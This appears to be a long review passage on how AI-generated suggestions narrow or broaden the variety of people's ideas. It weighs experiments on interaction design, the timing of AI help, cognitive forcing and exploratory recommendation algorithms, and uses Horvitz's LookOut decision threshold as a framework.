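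AI ideas can even increase variety. In an experiment by Gilbert and colleagues (2024), more than 800 people read ideas from ChatGPT or from earlier participants and then came up with their own. When people saw many AI ideas, the group's ideas became more varied, although individual ideas were no more creative. The comparison group seems to have read other people's ideas, which can also lead to copying, so the result doesn't show that seeing AI ideas leads to more variety than seeing no ideas at all.

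### Why people keep using the same source

Build-a-Breeze Castle may be a good toy, and each of the nine people may have earned a better rating by submitting it. But a toy company that received all nine entries would have only one toy idea. Doshi and Hauser compare the situation to a social dilemma, in which each person does better by making a choice that leaves the group worse off.

Suppose ten employees each send their manager one idea. Working alone, they would send ten different ideas, each worth 5 points out of 10. A language model offers all of them the same four ideas, each worth 6. Each employee gains a point by using the model, whatever the others do, but if all ten use it, the manager gets at most four different ideas. Someone who only rates each idea separately would see the higher scores and miss the loss of variety.

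A company that wants one excellent product may not mind less variety, since it could prefer four good ideas to ten mediocre ones. When Terwiesch and colleagues asked young people which of 400 products they would buy, 35 of the 40 highest-rated ideas came from GPT-4 and five from students. But purchase intentions don't reliably predict sales, so a company may want to invest in several different products.

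The incentive also depends on how people judge the work. If a jury sees nine identical toys, the tenth entrant has a reason to try something else. An employer who reads cover letters one at a time won't notice that one resembles many others, so applicants have less reason to be different. The judges in these experiments didn't reward people for differing from other participants, which may have made the model more attractive than it would be in a contest.

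This trade-off predates AI. In *Innovating with Generative AI*, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) describe how design contests that show everyone the leading entries get better entries on average, but less original ones, than contests that hide them. A widely used language model could have a similar effect across a whole industry. Deng and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 41 million research papers that linked AI tools to more productive scientists but a narrower range of topics. Such an analysis is weaker evidence of causation than an experiment.

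### Questions against suggestions

De Freitas and colleagues suggest that narrowing might happen in two steps. The model's ideas cluster around typical answers, and reading them makes it harder for a person to recall other ideas. A program that asks questions might avoid the second step, because the person still has to find the answer.

Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, tested this with 486 people in the United Kingdom. Participants looked for new uses for car features such as cameras, sensors and speakers. Some worked alone, while the others used GPT-4.1 in one of four ways:

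- *Open chat*: an ordinary chatbot without special instructions.
- *Rewriting*: the participant typed an idea of up to ten words, and the model turned it into a fuller and more original one.
- *Suggestions*: the participant wrote an idea, and the model proposed three alternatives and then three ways to develop it.
- *Questions*: the participant wrote an idea, the model supplied facts about car parts and an analogy from another field, and it then asked questions about the alternative the participant picked.

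Everyone could edit the final idea. Four people from a carmaker's innovation department rated its originality and usefulness. The researchers measured diversity by how far each idea's vector was from the average of the others in its group.

| Average | Quality | Diversity | Feeling of ownership (1 to 7) | Mental effort (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.68 | 0.343 | 6.11 | 57 |
| Open chat | 2.70 | 0.378 | 4.99 | 50 |
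| Rewriting | 3.11 | 0.309 | 5.03 | 41 |
| Suggestions | 2.78 | 0.333 | 5.24 | 58 |
| Questions | 2.96 | 0.379 | 5.71 | 60 |

Rewriting produced the best ideas and the least variety. Questions also improved quality significantly and produced significantly more varied ideas than rewriting did. Those ideas were no more varied than the ones from open chat, which didn't improve quality. People's sense of ownership was a poor guide to variety, since it was lowest with open chat and highest without AI.

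The evidence that suggestions narrowed people's ideas comes from comparing how far each person's first and final ideas were from the average of the group's first ideas. From first to final idea, this distance grew by 0.07 with questions and shrank by 0.03 with suggestions and 0.09 with rewriting. The final ideas in the suggestions group were still about as varied as those of people without AI (0.333 against 0.343), so any narrowing was slight.

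Part of the drop in variety with rewriting may come from length, because the first ideas had at most ten words and the model expanded them. Longer texts can score as more alike regardless of their content, as Liu and Shu found with online comments.

A sample of 20 conversations per group suggests why rewriting reduced variety. In 90% of the conversations with rewriting, people accepted the model's version without developing it further. In 60% of the conversations with questions, people developed their ideas substantially. One person started with using car cameras for video calls, then extended the idea to personal security after the model mentioned that the cameras could work in low light and infrared.

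In that example, a fact from the model, not a question, prompted the new idea. The experiment can't separate the effect of the questions from that of the facts and analogies. It is also unclear who wrote the three alternatives in this group, because the paper attributes them to the model in one passage and to the user in another.

### A different ranking for student products

In a second experiment, Maier and colleagues asked 640 people to invent a product for university students that would cost less than £40. Students rated the ideas. The researchers added a staged version of rewriting that let people choose between the model's proposals.

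The differences in the table are measured in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.8 large. The diversity figures for open chat and staged rewriting are inferred from other published comparisons.

| Second experiment | Quality compared with no AI | Diversity compared with one-step rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| Open chat | −0.08 | 0.87 |
| Questions | 0.49 | 0.39 |
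| Staged rewriting | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| One-step rewriting | 0.50 | 0 |

This time suggestions produced the most varied ideas. Questions again led to better ideas than working alone and more variety than one-step rewriting. But ideas produced with questions were clearly less varied than those from open chat, and not significantly more varied than those from staged rewriting. The three ways of using the model that improved quality all ranked below the other two in variety.

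The second experiment replicated the advantage of questions over one-step rewriting but not the overall ranking, although Maier and colleagues write that it replicated all their key findings. They suggest that the ranking changed because a product idea requires people to identify a real need, so suggestions served as inspiration. Neither experiment tested this explanation, and the two also differed in their word limits and judges.

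### The design or the model

Maier and colleagues conclude from these results that the loss of variety comes from interaction design and not from an inherent limitation of the models. Their experiments do show that interaction design affected how varied people's ideas were, because the researchers assigned people at random and gave every AI group the same model. But experiments with one model can't show that the choice of model doesn't matter.

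Terwiesch and colleagues compared several models on one task, proposing products for college students that cost up to $50. The human ideas came from 50 MBA students in a 2021 course, before ChatGPT. Those ideas had a diversity of 0.773, while the models ranged from 0.756 for GPT-4 Turbo down to 0.495 for o3-mini, which repeatedly proposed desk organizers. Because every model had the same task, the difference between them can't come from the interaction.

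The researchers also tried to get more variety out of a single model, GPT-4o:

| Source of the ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
| Students without AI | 0.773 |
| GPT-4o, answering as randomly chosen kinds of people | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving problems taken from students' ideas | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o, with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, drafting short ideas and revising them to differ | 0.698 |
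| GPT-4o without special instructions | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o, with a separate session for each idea | 0.452 |

In the third row, a person supplied the problem and the model supplied the solution. For example, one student noticed that high heels are uncomfortable to walk in and proposed a shoe with a removable heel. GPT-4o would receive that idea and look for another solution to the same problem. This approach closed about two thirds of the gap between GPT-4o and the students. But the researchers took the problems from the old course, so no student worked with the model this way. Giving GPT-4o random personas, such as a nursing student on night shifts, closed slightly more of the gap without any human idea.

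Both methods give the model a different starting point each time. Maier's participants did the same when they typed an idea of their own before the model responded, which may be why variety held up fairly well in most of their groups. If so, a good design makes up for the similarity of the model's ideas, and the result isn't evidence that the model produces varied ideas by itself.

The last row is the most relevant to collective diversity. When GPT-4o produces many ideas in one session, it can avoid repeating earlier ones. In separate sessions it has no access to the earlier ideas, so it often produces the same likely answers. A hundred people who each ask for one idea may therefore get a less varied set than one person who asks for a hundred.

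Some of the students' extra variety had little commercial value. The further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had proposed, the less likely people were to say they would buy it. But the students and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that scored above the midpoint for both novelty and purchase intent, so the model's advantage came mostly from appealing but familiar products.

### Newer models

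Newer models don't reliably produce more varied ideas. According to Axios' report on the ChatGPT reanalysis, GPT-4 produced more diverse ideas than GPT-3.5 but far fewer than people did. Terwiesch and colleagues found the reverse for the original GPT-4, which scored 0.585 for diversity against 0.680 for a version of GPT-3.5. Several later models came close to the students' score, and a random mix of ideas from four companies' models scored 0.763, not significantly below the students.

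Deng and colleagues found that the overlap between ideas from separate sessions may be getting worse. They compared 99 people with 99 separate GPT-4o sessions, each proposing ten fitness products one after another. Within a session, the model's ideas covered new categories about as quickly as a person's did. Across all sessions, though, the model produced 89 different combinations of field, need and product form, while the people produced 208.

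Someone who asks GPT-4o for ten ideas therefore gets a list about as varied as one a person would write, but can't tell from it that other users are getting much the same ideas.

The researchers then looked only at the first idea from each session, in random groups of ten. People's first ideas covered an average of 14.3 categories, GPT-4o's covered 8.7, and a newer model's, gpt-5.6-sol, covered 4.2. Ten identical ideas would cover three, so the newer model's first ideas fell into almost the same categories every time. Deng and colleagues suspect that training for reliability and following instructions pushes models toward a single preferred answer, though they didn't test this.

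Instructions could make GPT-4o's ideas more varied than people's. The model took on ordinary personas, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, then drafted short ideas and revised them to be more distinct. In samples of 83 sessions and 83 people, the model produced 240 combinations and the people produced 196. The methods ranked in the same order with gpt-5.6-sol and a recent Gemini model. The same draft-and-revise procedure did not make people's ideas more varied.

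These sessions had no human users, so they show how varied a model's suggestions can be, not how varied people's ideas would be after reading them. Few people are likely to give a chatbot a random persona before asking for help, so the benefit would depend on software that does it for them.

### Less diversity now, more novelty later?

Ghafouri (2025), in *The Variance Paradox*, argues that the loss of variety could eventually lead to more new ideas. The paper is theoretical and reports no data of its own. Ghafouri expects AI to standardize work within each field first, which would make its ideas easier to understand and reuse in other fields. For example, a screenwriter might combine the now familiar structure of a Western with characters from science fiction. Diversity would fall at first. Novelty would recover later, but only if people actively select and combine what AI produces.

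Lower diversity and higher novelty can occur together. The stories in Doshi and Hauser's experiment were more alike but were rated more novel. Both measures were taken at the same time, so this result doesn't show the later recovery that Ghafouri predicts. In the study by Terwiesch and colleagues, GPT-4's ideas scored lower on both novelty and diversity.

Ghafouri says the theory would fail if novelty either kept falling after AI became widespread or rose at once. An immediate rise would be easy to recognize, but a continued fall would be hard to tell from a delayed recovery, because the length of the delay varies by field and the theory sets no limit on it. A defender could always say that the recovery hasn't started yet or that people haven't been selective enough. Experiments that last an afternoon can't settle the question.

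### After the help is gone

If reading a model's ideas makes it harder to think of others, the effect might continue when people work alone again. *Human Creativity in the Age of LLMs* (Kumar, Jordan and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 460 people. Participants had two minutes per object to think of unusual uses for three everyday objects, such as a tire or a shoe. One group saw seven ideas from GPT-4o for each object, another saw seven strategies for finding ideas, and a third had no help. Everyone then played the game Snake for a minute before thinking of uses for one more object without help.

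Working alone, the people who had seen ready-made ideas did not come up with significantly less original or less varied ideas than those who had never had help. The people who had seen strategies had significantly less original ideas than the group without help, and each person's ideas were more alike. In simulated groups, different people's ideas were also more alike. Kumar and colleagues think people may have kept applying the same strategies to every object.

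The result is surprising because strategies leave more of the thinking to the user than ready-made ideas do. It also complicates the case for asking users questions instead of giving them suggestions. The results may differ because the questions in Maier's experiment responded to each person's own idea, while Kumar's participants all received strategies from one standard brainstorming method. Kumar's experiment had no group that received strategies written by people, so the method itself, rather than the AI, may have caused the narrowing.

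Ready-made ideas didn't reduce collective diversity even while people could see them. Participants saw a random seven of 20 ideas for each object, so their lists differed. They also submitted about two fewer ideas per round than they were shown, and the ideas they submitted were less original on average than GPT-4o's, so many people apparently preferred their own.

Carry-over also appeared in a second experiment, in which 640 people worked on puzzles with one right answer. Participants had to find a word that connects three others, such as "book" for "shelf", "log" and "worm". When participants later worked alone, those who had received hints from GPT-4o solved 10.6 percentage points fewer puzzles than those who had received no help.

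Both experiments took about ten minutes and tested people almost immediately afterward, so they can't show whether using AI for months would have a lasting effect. People may not notice such an effect themselves. Those who had seen the ready-made ideas said the final object was easier, but their ideas for it were no better than anyone else's.

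## Design choices: when, how much and in what form to suggest

Maier and colleagues compared several ways for a program to present help. A more basic choice is whether to make a suggestion at all. Horvitz gave a rule for this in the 1999 paper on LookOut, a scheduling add-on for Outlook. The program predicts what the user wants to do and acts only if the prediction is likely enough to be right.

### Horvitz's threshold

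LookOut can be right or wrong about whether a user wants to schedule something, and it can either act or do nothing. A designer gives each of the four outcomes a value between 0 and 1. The values here are invented:

| | User wants to schedule | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| LookOut acts | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| LookOut does nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

If *p* is the probability that the user wants to schedule something, the expected value of each choice is the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

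**Acting** = 1.0 × *p* + 0.5 × (1 − *p*) = 0.5 + 0.5*p*

**Doing nothing** = 0.4 × *p* + 1.0 × (1 − *p*) = 1 − 0.6*p*

The two are equal when 1.1*p* = 0.5, which makes *p* about 0.45. LookOut should therefore act if it is more than 45% sure. The same algebra works for any four values:

**Threshold** = harm ÷ (harm + benefit)

The harm is how much worse off acting leaves a user who doesn't have the goal (1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5). The benefit is how much better off it leaves a user who does (1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6).

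Horvitz points out that these values change with the situation. An unwanted calendar does more harm when the user is concentrating on another task, which raises the threshold. It does less harm on a large screen, where it covers less of the user's work. A user in a hurry loses more when the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold.

LookOut can also ask before acting. A question is less useful than a correct action but less annoying than a wrong one. Suppose a question is worth 0.8 if the user wants to schedule something and 0.9 if not. LookOut should then do nothing if the chance that the user wants to schedule something is below 20%, ask if it is between 20% and 67%, and act if it is higher. Users can change the values or set the two thresholds directly.

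### Putting a price on lost exploration

Horvitz's four values don't explicitly include lost independent exploration, but one could extend the rule by subtracting a penalty for it from the value of acting. The penalty applies whether the guess is right or wrong, because even a correct suggestion can stop someone from thinking of alternatives. With a penalty of 0.2, acting is worth 0.8 if the guess is right and 0.3 if it is wrong, and the threshold rises from 0.45 to 0.7 ÷ 1.1, or 0.64.

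The threshold depends heavily on the size of the loss. At a loss of 0.6, the threshold reaches 1, so the program should never make a suggestion. If suggestions instead bring up options the user would have missed, the loss becomes a gain, and a gain of 0.2 lowers the threshold to 0.27.

This loss is very hard to measure, because a designer would need to know what the user would have tried without the suggestion. Designers could estimate the average loss by withholding suggestions from randomly chosen users, but not the loss for one person at one moment. Asking users is unreliable, since most writers who used slanted assistants didn't notice the influence. Some of the loss also falls on other people, such as the toy company that receives nine copies of one idea.

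The rule also depends on guessing the user's goal, and an analyst exploring a new dataset may not have one yet. For such tasks, the threshold is more useful for thinking about the trade-off than as a setting to program. Designers can still try to reduce the downsides of suggestions, for example by letting people think for themselves first.

### Before or after the user's own attempt

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, asked 60 people for arguments supporting a health claim, for example that urine can make a jellyfish sting more painful. Half could use GPT-4 from the start. The others had to write at least three ideas before opening the AI panel.

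People who started alone wrote an average of 5.6 ideas, compared with 3.9 for those who had AI from the start, though this difference could be due to chance (p = .063). The ideas of those who started alone were significantly less similar to the AI's, but each person's list was not significantly more varied.

The procedure explains part of these results. The group that started alone couldn't copy its first three ideas from an AI it hadn't seen yet, so those ideas were bound to lower its similarity score. That group also worked about 24% longer. In that time, the people who had AI from the start would have reached about 4.8 ideas at their own pace, so the extra time accounts for roughly half of the gap in the number of ideas. The experiment also had no group that never used AI, so it can't show whether late access is better than none.

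*Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) included such a group and also varied the time available. The 393 participants played city council members deciding whether the city should accept a company's plan for dealing with water it had contaminated and drop its lawsuits in return. They had seven documents and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay explaining their decision.

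Some participants could use a GPT-4o chatbot that had all the documents. Essays earned points for valid arguments, references to documents and judgments about whether a source was trustworthy. They lost points for made-up facts, writing errors and repetition.

| Access to the chatbot | Average score, 10 minutes | Average score, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| First third of the time | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
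| Last third of the time | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start scored significantly higher than people who got it at the end, many of whom had too little time left to use it well. With 30 minutes, the order reversed, but no two groups differed significantly. The claim in the paper's abstract that early access "impaired" performance when people had enough time is therefore too strong for the essay scores.

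The extra 20 minutes raised scores by three to four points for people who started alone, compared with about one point for people who had the chatbot from the start. This result is better supported.

Zhi and colleagues also counted arguments that the chatbot hadn't mentioned to the person who wrote them, which comes close to measuring self-initiated exploration. With the extra time, people who had the chatbot from the start added at most 0.3 such arguments on average. People with late access added 1.8, and people with no access added 2.1.

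This count exaggerates the difference because it leaves out a person's own argument if the chatbot also mentioned it, which couldn't happen to people without a chatbot. In total, the 30-minute essays contained 4.4 to 4.6 valid arguments when people had the chatbot from the start, and 5.1 to 5.3 when they had it late or not at all.

Late access also made some essays more balanced. Among people with 30 minutes, the number of arguments for and against the company's offer differed by an average of 3.4 with late access and 4.4 without AI. Eight people who had argued only against the offer added about two arguments in its favor once they could use the chatbot.

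An experiment with teams seems to favor the opposite timing. In *Too Late to Prune* (2026), teams that had an AI assistant while searching for ideas received an average creativity rating of 4.88, compared with 4.52 for teams that got it later, while selecting ideas, and 4.39 for teams without AI. Early and late teams sent the assistant about the same number of queries, so the amount of use doesn't explain the difference between them.

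However, the "late" teams here had reached the selection stage, while Qin's "late" users were still adding to their lists. Both results are compatible with having a program wait for people's first ideas, then offer its own before they start choosing. Neither experiment compared that schedule with the alternatives, and a creativity rating doesn't measure how varied a team's ideas were.

### Making people think first

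Researchers who study decisions use the term *cognitive forcing* for designs that interrupt quick, habitual judgment so that the user reasons before accepting advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation. A doctor, for example, might have to use a checklist, pause before diagnosing a patient, or name an alternative before accepting a diagnosis.

Buçinca and colleagues tested three forms of cognitive forcing in 2021, including one that delayed the AI's suggestion. According to *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024), the three forms reduced overreliance more than AI explanations did. This fits the epidemic experiment, in which keywords and confidence scores had no detectable effect on overreliance.

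But users gave the lowest ratings to the forms that worked best. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often found them frustrating, complex or cumbersome, and warns that too many interruptions can also worsen performance. Annoyance and lost exploration are both costs under Horvitz's rule, but users report annoyance at once and may never notice that they explored less. A company that improves its software by following user ratings might therefore remove the features that best prevent overreliance.

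The 2021 results concern decisions with AI advice, and *Emerging Reliance Behaviors* raises the question of whether forcing also works when people write with AI. The experiments by Qin and Zhi provide some evidence, because withholding AI at the start is a strict form of delay. In Qin's experiment, people who had to wait for AI kept more of their own ideas and didn't feel worse about the work. They rated their autonomy at 4.4 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for people who had AI from the start, and felt more ownership of the ideas. But Qin and colleagues didn't report ratings of frustration with the wait.

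Preventing overreliance also does not necessarily prevent narrowing. Someone who pauses and correctly rejects a bad suggestion may still have considered only that suggestion and one idea of their own. The medical rule about naming an alternative is more relevant to exploration because it requires the person to produce another option.

### When the program speaks first

Letting people start alone works only if they are able to. Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery*, studied social media users who often can't, because they are bored with their feed but don't know what they would rather see. One of them described opening the search box and staring at it.

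The program Red-Rec shows a button after the user has scrolled past about 20 posts. When the user taps it, the program describes the feed, for example as 75% food and fashion, and mentions other subjects the user has lingered on. It then offers three or four options to click, such as more travel, less food or a surprise. After at most one follow-up question, it gradually mixes new posts into the feed.

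Twenty-eight people tried an ordinary feed and a feed with a search box. Half then used Red-Rec, and the other half used a chat window that displayed an offer of help and did nothing more until they replied. People had 15 minutes to explore each feed, which initially drew about 80% of its posts from two or three of 14 categories.

| Average | Feed only | Search box | Chat | Red-Rec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
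| Categories browsed | 2.8 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 7.4 |
| Characters typed | 0 | 18 | 73 | 6 |
| Seconds until a post from a rare category | 412 | 198 | 247 | 89 |

Red-Rec users browsed significantly more categories than chat users, although most of them typed nothing. The increase in breadth is large, but it is much weaker evidence of self-initiated exploration, because the program presented many of the new posts. Someone who clicks "surprise me" has decided to look elsewhere but lets the program choose where.

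Xie and Qi attribute the difference to the AI starting the conversation. But Red-Rec also described the feed, offered ready-made options, asked a follow-up question and mixed in new posts. A chat window with the same clickable options might have done nearly as well. Only half of the chat users opened the window in the first five minutes, and three of the seven who didn't said they hadn't noticed the icon, so part of the problem may have been that the icon was hard to see.

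The two groups felt about equally in control (5.1 out of 7 with Red-Rec and 4.9 with chat). Red-Rec users scored higher on a separate sense-of-agency scale (5.4 compared with 4.1), even though the program had done more of the steering.

Clicking options may also help people put requests in their own words. Thirteen of the 14 Red-Rec users only clicked in the first round, but four of the nine who returned for a third round typed a request. In a preliminary study, some people wanted to type once they had a direction. A program could therefore begin with options and then leave more of the initiative to the user.

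How often a program should offer suggestions depends on the task. Nine of the 12 people in the preliminary study preferred a program that comments after several minutes to one that waits for a request or comments after every refresh. They wanted less help during focused work, such as comparing products before buying one. The TurboVis analysts also wanted suggestions less when they had a specific question.

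### One suggestion or many

There is little direct evidence on how many suggestions a program should show. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, access to up to five story ideas didn't make stories more alike than access to one. The tests of chart recommenders suggest that people who see more suggestions don't necessarily engage with more of them.

Whether everyone sees the same list may matter more than how long it is. Kumar and colleagues varied the list between users, which avoids giving everyone the same starting point but means some people see a slightly worse list.

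The speed of AI suggestions may also matter. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) warns that unrestricted use of AI in groups can replace ideas that people would have had. It suggests separate phases for human and AI ideas, slower AI output and a suitable number of AI ideas. These proposals are untested, and the paper doesn't specify what number is suitable.

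Designers also have to decide how much of the work the program should do. Wang, Chen and Yang (2026), in *The impact of human-AI co-creation on perceived creativity in generative AI art*, had 300 people make a picture of a future city in harmony with nature. With low AI involvement, the program offered only limited suggestions. With moderate involvement, people wrote prompts, chose styles and generated several rounds of pictures. With high involvement, they mostly picked from finished pictures.

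People with moderate AI involvement rated their work as more creative than the other two groups did, and felt more agency. But the three versions also differed in what people could control, so the result doesn't identify a best amount of AI. The high-involvement group might have been happier with the same number of pictures if they could have changed the prompt. The ratings also measure how people felt about their own work, not how many possibilities they considered.

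### Familiar or deliberately different

A program can suggest more of what a user already likes or push them toward something new. In *Similarity and Consistency in Algorithm-Guided Exploration*, Bao, Danwitz and colleagues (2022) compared these approaches using a *multi-armed bandit* task, in which participants made 70 choices among ten boxes. Each box gave a different number of points on average, but the amount varied each time. To earn the most points, people had to try enough boxes to find a good one (exploration) and then keep choosing it (exploitation).

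An algorithm recommended a box before each choice. It gave every box a score and recommended the one with the highest:

**Score** = estimated average points + *φ* × uncertainty about that estimate

The weight *φ* sets how strongly the algorithm favors boxes it knows little about. The researchers used three versions, with weights of 0.4, 1.4 and 3.3. In this invented example, one box has paid well in 24 tries and another is still unopened:

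| | Estimate | Uncertainty | Score at 0.4 | Score at 1.4 | Score at 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar box | 60 | 2 | **60.8** | 62.8 | 66.6 |
| Unopened box | 50 | 10 | 54.0 | **64.0** | **83.0** |

The algorithm with the lowest weight recommends the familiar box, while the other two recommend the unopened one. In simulations without people, the algorithms with the lowest and highest weights earned the same number of points, so neither gave better advice overall.

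The analysis covers 587 people. Everyone did three rounds of the task alone, then three more either alone or with advice from one version of the algorithm.

| Later rounds, average | No advice | Weight 0.4 | Weight 1.4 | Weight 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches between boxes per round | 22.3 | 14.6 | 16.7 | 26.0 |
| Choices that matched the advice (out of 70) | – | 57 | 54 | 35 |
| Points per choice | 58.9 | 60.4 | 60.8 | 60.0 |

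People's choices matched the most exploratory algorithm much less often. Someone who has found a good box will often choose it with or without advice, so the researchers used each person's choices in the early rounds to estimate how much the advice changed their later ones. By this measure too, people more readily followed an algorithm that explored less than they did. The researchers suggest that consistent advice looks more expert, while advice to keep trying new boxes can look random.

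People who explored more than the algorithm also improved more with its advice. Some of that improvement may have come from practice instead, because people who switch boxes too often have more room to improve, and this comparison left out the group without advice.

The algorithm could also look worse when people ignore it. If a person never opens a recommended box, the uncertainty about that box stays high, so the algorithm keeps recommending it. In the journal version, Danwitz, Dvorak and colleagues (2025) warn that guidance can reinforce established patterns when people disregard exploratory advice.

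Exploring less was often sensible in this task because switching away from the best box tends to lose points. Writers and designers, however, have no single best option to find. Counting switches also doesn't show how many options people tried, since someone who alternates between two boxes switches constantly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which advice people accept than about whether advice narrows creative work. It suggests that a program offering unfamiliar options may need to explain why they are worth considering.

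Unfamiliar suggestions may be most useful to people who know enough to judge them. Lazar, Lifshitz and colleagues (2025) report in *Domain Experts are Essential for Creativity in the Algorithmic Age* that experts produced 11% more creative solutions when they used search algorithms designed to return diverse information. With standard search tools, experts did no better than novices.

### What experts ask for

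Experts don't necessarily ask for unfamiliar suggestions. In *Recommendations for Visualization Recommendations*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 public-health analysts about charts of a large US health survey. The analysts sketched charts they would recommend to a client who wanted to influence public policy, then built them in Tableau with a designer's help. Finally, they chose the most valuable charts from a gallery that mixed human and automatic recommendations.

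The analysts wanted simple charts with one clear message. They also wanted charts relevant to their field, often showing two variables, one of which they expected to affect the other. They wanted interesting results and were reluctant to recommend a chart without a clear trend or a difference between groups.

A recommender that meets these wishes would save analysts from irrelevant charts, but it could also narrow what they see in the data. It would tend to show relationships they already expect and leave out findings that two things are unrelated. According to the paper, favoring strong patterns can also produce false positives, as in TurboVis.

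These preferences may be weaker when analysts explore for themselves, because the task was to choose charts for someone else. A policy client needs a clear message, while an analyst who is just starting may learn more from a confusing chart. The researchers recommend that designers build analysts' context and expectations into recommenders. A recommender could then find charts that contradict those expectations as well as charts that fit them.

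### Finished work or something to complete

A suggestion can also leave part of the work to the user. LookOut can open the calendar at the right week without choosing a time. Voyager 2's wildcards let the analyst decide what question to ask. In Maier's experiments, people were given questions and had to find the answers themselves.

Ru argues that complete, fluent or very concrete AI content may strongly anchor people who see it early. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues suspected that Midjourney's polished pictures had this effect but didn't test rougher ones. Chan, Ding and colleagues (2024) found in *Formulating or Fixating* that the way a program presents examples also matters in problem solving.

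More direct evidence comes from music. *Decomposing the Associative Chain* (2026) describes a program that leads people from a theme to a piece of AI-generated music through intermediate steps. People who used the steps wrote descriptions with more specific musical features and richer cultural and emotional detail. They also interpreted the same complex theme in more varied ways.

But they also spent longer on their ideas, which may explain part of the benefit. Time also matters when choosing a design. Someone who needs background music in five minutes may prefer a finished track, while a composer looking for a new direction may find the extra steps worth the time.
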